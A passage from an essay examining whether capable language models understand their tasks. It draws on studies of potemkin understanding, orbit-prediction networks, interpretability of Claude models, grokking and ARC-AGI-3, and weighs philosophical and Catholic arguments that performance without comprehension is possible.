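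Other institutions require less. Maruccia (2026) reports that arXiv, the online archive where researchers in many sciences post their papers, holds authors fully responsible for the contents, however they produced them. It bans authors for a year if they leave in clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. An author can satisfy that rule by checking carefully, but a person with some skill can check each step of a proof and still have no idea why anyone would have thought of it.

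A video tests understanding better than a paper does, but still not very well. An author could memorize an explanation written by an AI system, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask what would happen without one of the assumptions. Live examinations would reveal more, but just watching 1,665 talks of 20 to 30 minutes each would take 555 to 833 hours, and STOC doesn't require its reviewers to watch any of them.

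## Whether capable language models understand

People who submit an AI-written proof may not understand it, but the AI system might. Many people think it must, because they can't imagine anything proving a new theorem without understanding it. They are relying on the performer claim, that a thing can do a demanding task well only if it understands the task. Other people use the same claim to reach the opposite conclusion.

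### One claim, two conclusions

In an article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They started from the common idea that a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. The philosopher Edward Feser criticized their argument in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report. A reader who commented under Feser's article started instead from the premise that chatbots understand nothing, and argued that something that doesn't understand what it is doing "can never be fully reliable".

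If competence requires comprehension, a competent machine must comprehend, and a machine that doesn't comprehend can't really be competent. We can't tell from this claim alone which of these describes a language model. The *Nature* article assumes that the machine is capable, while Feser's reader assumes that it doesn't understand.

Others deny that capable language models understand. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, writes that some computer systems are smarter than the smartest people in certain domains but understand nothing of what they do. He pictures smartness and understanding as two axes, and thinks AI has made exponential progress along the first and none along the second.

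To choose between these positions, we need evidence about understanding that goes beyond counting a machine's successes.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers can test a class with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a human exam is a valid test for a machine only if the machine's misunderstandings resemble a person's. Otherwise the machine could answer the questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages.

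In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of each concept, write an example, and edit one. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they got about 28 percent of the yes-or-no judgments wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They failed the other two tasks 40 percent of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

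People can also recite a definition they can't apply, so the researchers tried a stricter test, in which a model had to give the definition and judge several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. The researchers also gave examples of failures that, they say, no person who understood the concept would make. Giving people the same test would have been better evidence, especially for questions such as whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias.

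Another of their tests checked whether models are consistent. A model produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, while o3-mini, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, did so in under 2 percent. But when o3-mini had to write a question, answer it and then grade the answer, about a third of its grades were wrong.

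All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the point about exams doesn't depend on the rates. A high score on a test designed for people is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person, because we know much less about how machines can go wrong.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has found the laws behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where planets would go next, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point of its orbit.

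By Newton's law, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. The network predicted forces poorly, even though a few examples should have been enough if it had learned this law from the orbits. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law that changed depending on which data they used.

Their method builds on the no free lunch theorem, which Dembski had used to argue against evolution. No way of learning is best for every possible problem, so each learner must favour some patterns over others when it has little data. To find out which patterns a network favours, the team gives it many small new tasks and observes how it handles cases the data doesn't cover. The team found that networks trained on the board game Othello were guided more by which moves were legal than by the position of the pieces. Two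 different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that treats such boards alike can still play legally.

Despite its failure, the orbit network may still understand something about orbits. Kepler also predicted the planets' positions without knowing Newton's law. He understood that orbits are ellipses, but he couldn't explain why, and his laws didn't cover falling objects.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the network had missed the law. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given each bin its own symbol. The network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it had only a rough map of space, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

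Liu and colleagues gave their network plain coordinates, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they let it see only the most recent positions. These are enough for anyone who knows the force, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

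and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. With a long history to look at, the network could draw an ellipse through the old points and continue the curve. With a short one it couldn't, and it began to represent forces.

Knowing which law they wanted the network to find must have helped Liu's team choose the changes, but the changes themselves aren't specific to gravity. Their result suggests that learning to predict can lead to either Kepler's understanding or Newton's, depending on which shortcuts are available. Accurate predictions alone don't show which one a network has.

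The orbit network was also tiny compared with a language model of 2026, which can state Newton's law and write a program that applies it. The language model was trained on physicists' explanations, whereas the orbit network was trained only on positions. The experiment weakens the general inference that a system that predicts well has grasped the underlying cause, but because of these differences it doesn't show that current language models are ignorant of physics.

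### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

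When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This wasn't the method they had found inside the model. Presumably the model had learned its own way to add, and had separately learned from human writing how people explain addition.

Asking for an explanation is a less reliable test of understanding for a language model than for a person. A student who correctly explains carrying in addition probably uses it. A language model can learn the explanation and the skill from different parts of its training, so it may explain carrying correctly but add numbers another way.

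The model may still have understood addition. Its account of carrying correctly explained why 36 and 59 make 95, and was wrong only about how the model itself got the answer. People can be just as wrong about how they do things, as most cyclists are about how they turn left.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model, and it gave the sum without writing out any steps. The leading models of 2026 usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. They can refer back to what they have written, so the steps can be part of the method as well as a description of it. But the steps may still be an incomplete or inaccurate record of what happens inside the model.

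### Looking for understanding inside a model

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses research of this kind to argue that a model can understand to different degrees. The paper treats understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and looks for connections at three levels: concepts, facts and principles.

A model has something like a concept if one internal pattern, called a feature, links the many ways a thing can appear. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when text in several languages named or only described the bridge, and when the model was shown a picture of it. It was much less active for other bridges. To check that the feature affected the model's behavior, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model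 what its physical form was. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

At the next level, that of facts, a model connects its features, so that "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" reflects a link between the man and the sport, as well as a common string of words. Beckmann and Queloz also include tracking a changing situation, such as a game in progress, at this level. The evidence here is harder to interpret. Researchers have read the position of the pieces from the internal activity of networks trained on Othello, but Vafa and colleagues argue that information can be readable in this way without the network using it.

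At the level of principles, a model replaces many memorised facts with a rule. This can happen suddenly, as one researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had memorised its training examples early and seemed to have stopped improving, but when the researcher came back, it could solve problems it had never seen.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens in one such network. Its task was clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a clock with 12 hours, except that its clock had 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on fewer than a third of them. Storing every answer separately would take log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in all. Instead the network came to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles, using the rule

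cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which gives the right answer for every pair. It had found a real principle, though nobody had taught it any trigonometry. It also couldn't explain the rule or do anything else with it, so it had only a small part of what we mean by comprehension.

A large language model can use all these mechanisms at once, along with memorised passages and crude rules of thumb. Its method for adding 36 and 59 is also a mixture. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanism a model uses in a particular task, not whether language models in general understand. That fits Dennett's view that comprehension comes in degrees, but it is of limited help to a user, who sees only the answer and can't tell whether it came from a principle or a shortcut.

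### Why we look for understanding

In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann ask why people have a concept of understanding. They answer that it serves as a proxy for whether a person will succeed in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones, which matters because we constantly have to decide whom to rely on and learn from. We can't follow a doctor for ten years to find out, but a good explanation of a diagnosis is a fairly reliable sign that she will also cope with an unusual case.

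The performer claim may seem obvious because people who can do difficult intellectual work nearly always understand it, so we get used to inferring one from the other. That habit may not work for machines. We have less need to judge a model's competence by its explanations, because we can run it on ten thousand cases overnight and count its mistakes. Its explanations are also a less reliable sign of competence than a person's, because it learned to explain from an enormous number of human explanations. But even ten thousand cases may leave out the one that matters, so we still have to ask how the model will handle something new.

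Another argument is that a machine can't predict text really well without understanding it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story. To reliably predict the name that comes after "the murderer is", a model has to make sense of the clues.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine would be competent without comprehension, but nobody could build it. If each word of a conversation could be followed by ten sensible choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that can talk about almost anything has to store far less than the table and work out the rest from regularities in language or in the world.

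In information theory, the best description of some data makes this sum as small as possible:

length of the model + length of the data once we have the model

Kepler's laws are short, and they compress a planet's whole path into a few numbers. Some computer scientists say that comprehension is nothing more than compression. Queloz and Beckmann disagree. A stenographer could also shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions by writing them in shorthand, but would learn nothing about planets, because shorthand relies on regularities in the notation, whereas Kepler found regularities in the planets' motion. Sutskever's argument shows that a capable language model must have found a great many regularities, but not that they are all of Kepler's kind.

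A system trained only to predict may develop what Queloz and Beckmann call *opaque understanding*, which is too complicated for anyone to state or teach. They think many neural networks end up with this kind of understanding, as do the largest climate models.

Their account allows a defensible version of the performer claim. Anything that can do intellectual work well across many unfamiliar cases must have a model of how the parts of the subject relate, and they define understanding as having such a model. But much of this is true by definition. By the same definition, even a program that makes zip files has a shallow understanding of repeated strings of letters. A person who says that a chemist must understand chemistry usually means more than that.

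### The argument from brittleness

A system is brittle if it does well in familiar conditions but fails unpredictably when they change. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer called the "unpredictable errors and lack of robust generalization abilities" of AI systems key signs that the systems don't understand (quoted in Queloz and Beckmann).

Descartes had made a similar argument in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, which would show that it wasn't acting from understanding. He argued that reason can be used in any situation, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each one.

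The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was a good test of this argument. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. People could solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored under 1 percent. In November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

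Someone who took the March score as a sign that AI systems don't understand should take the November scores as a sign that they understand more than before. How much more depends partly on why the two November scores differ. If the adapted setup only presented the games in a form the model could handle, it helped the model as glasses help a person. If it suggested how to play, some of the competence belonged to the engineers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends always judging the whole system, including its tools. This is sensible if we want to know what a system can do. One system with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without tools scored 0.44 at best. But if a change of setup lowers a system's score by 30 points, its competence is still somewhat brittle.

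AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so the proof can't have been in any model's training text. This is strong evidence against the idea that these systems only repeat what they have read. It is weaker evidence about brittleness, which concerns a system's worst results rather than its best. KataGo's best play was also superhuman, despite its blind spot for slow encirclement. ARC-AGI-3 is the better test of brittleness because it covers many unfamiliar tasks.

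Haselager's example of an alien mistake comes from 2020, when he told the chatbot Kuki that he had lost control over his fingers and it asked whether he had tried looking on a hand. Kuki relied mostly on rules and replies that its developer had written, so the question may well have been a programmer's joke, though Haselager takes it to reveal how language models work.

He also argues that even if such mistakes become rare, language models will still have no grasp of meaning, because they will still work with syntax and statistics. That may be right, but then the mistakes were never the real evidence. If mistakes are evidence that a system doesn't understand, their disappearance must be some evidence that it does.

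### Arguments that success can't answer

Some arguments that language models don't understand would apply however well the models performed. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines an intelligent ant from a world with nothing in common with ours. By coincidence, its language has the same words as English, in the same patterns, but every word means something different. A model that had learned only those patterns couldn't tell whether a word had the human meaning or the ant's. Nissani concludes that such a model can't understand any of its words.

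The argument works only if every sentence that people might plausibly write about rivers, taxes and toothache would be just as plausible as a sentence about something else in the ant's world. Nissani infers that two languages could match this completely because each could exist separately, but that doesn't follow. Even if they could, a remote possibility of error doesn't usually stop us from understanding something. Many current models also train on pictures, which the ant's world would have to match too.

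Feser's argument is about how AI works. He thinks the *Nature* article defines intelligence so loosely that an imitation would qualify, as pyrite would count as gold if we defined gold as a yellow metal. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Doing mathematics or science results from this capacity. He compares AI to a stage magician. We know a magician's trick isn't real magic, however good it is, because sleight of hand couldn't produce magic. Similarly, he argues, computers can only simulate thought because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols. This is close to Searle's Chinese room argument.

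Feser's comparison with magic assumes what he needs to prove. We agree in advance that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether a physical process can amount to grasping a meaning. Nerve cells also respond only to physical and chemical signals. Feser can answer that the human intellect isn't physical, but then his argument depends on that belief more than on anything about computers.

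Feser also offers a testable explanation for AI programs' mistakes. A word such as "love" doesn't always express the concept of love, he says, and writers can convey the concept without the word. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions that don't name the bridge, and even to pictures. This shows that the model can respond to a subject and not just to the spelling of words, though it doesn't prove that the model grasps meaning in Feser's sense.

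### Ability without intellect

The Catholic Church has taken a similar position on AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) grants that AI can rival or surpass people in speed and skill, and can find solutions its programmers didn't foresee. It says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". Following Aquinas, it distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from the direct grasp of a truth, and treats both as parts of human intelligence. It also ties human intelligence to having a body, relationships with other people, and an openness to truth and goodness.

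Pope Leo XIV addressed the same question in his first encyclical, in May 2026. He presented it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, but "they do not understand what they produce". His reason is that they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

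Leo means more by "understand" than the ability to explain, adapt and handle new cases. Someone could agree with him that a machine doesn't know from within what friendship is and still think it understands algebra. Lin makes this distinction, granting language models "functional understanding" in limited domains but denying that they have the human, experiential kind.

Anyone who says that a machine can do a demanding task well without understanding it has given up the performer claim for that task. One way to avoid this is to say that the machine only imitates doing the task. This is plausible for comforting a friend, but an imitation of a proof with every step correct is a proof. Another way is to say that the ability belongs to the people who made the machine. The Vatican's note calls AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. This relies on the maker claim, but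 the makers of these systems couldn't have written the proofs themselves.

A third option is to limit the claim to fewer tasks. The note says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or form authentic relationships. The word "currently" suggests that a machine might one day give moral advice as good as a wise person's. The Church could then say either that the machine had discernment or that discernment is more than giving good advice. The note seems to imply the second answer, since it says that human intelligence isn't primarily about completing tasks.

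Theologians lose little by giving up the performer claim, because the design argument doesn't depend on it. Aquinas and Paley both started from things that serve purposes they don't understand. But theologians do lose Descartes's argument that people have rational souls because they can do things no machine could.

The Vatican's note also gives a moral reason not to rely on such a list. If people's value depended on the work they can do, a baby or an unconscious patient would be worth less than a healthy adult, and everyone would be worth less each time a machine learned a new skill. The note instead bases human dignity on being created in the image of God, which doesn't depend on ability.
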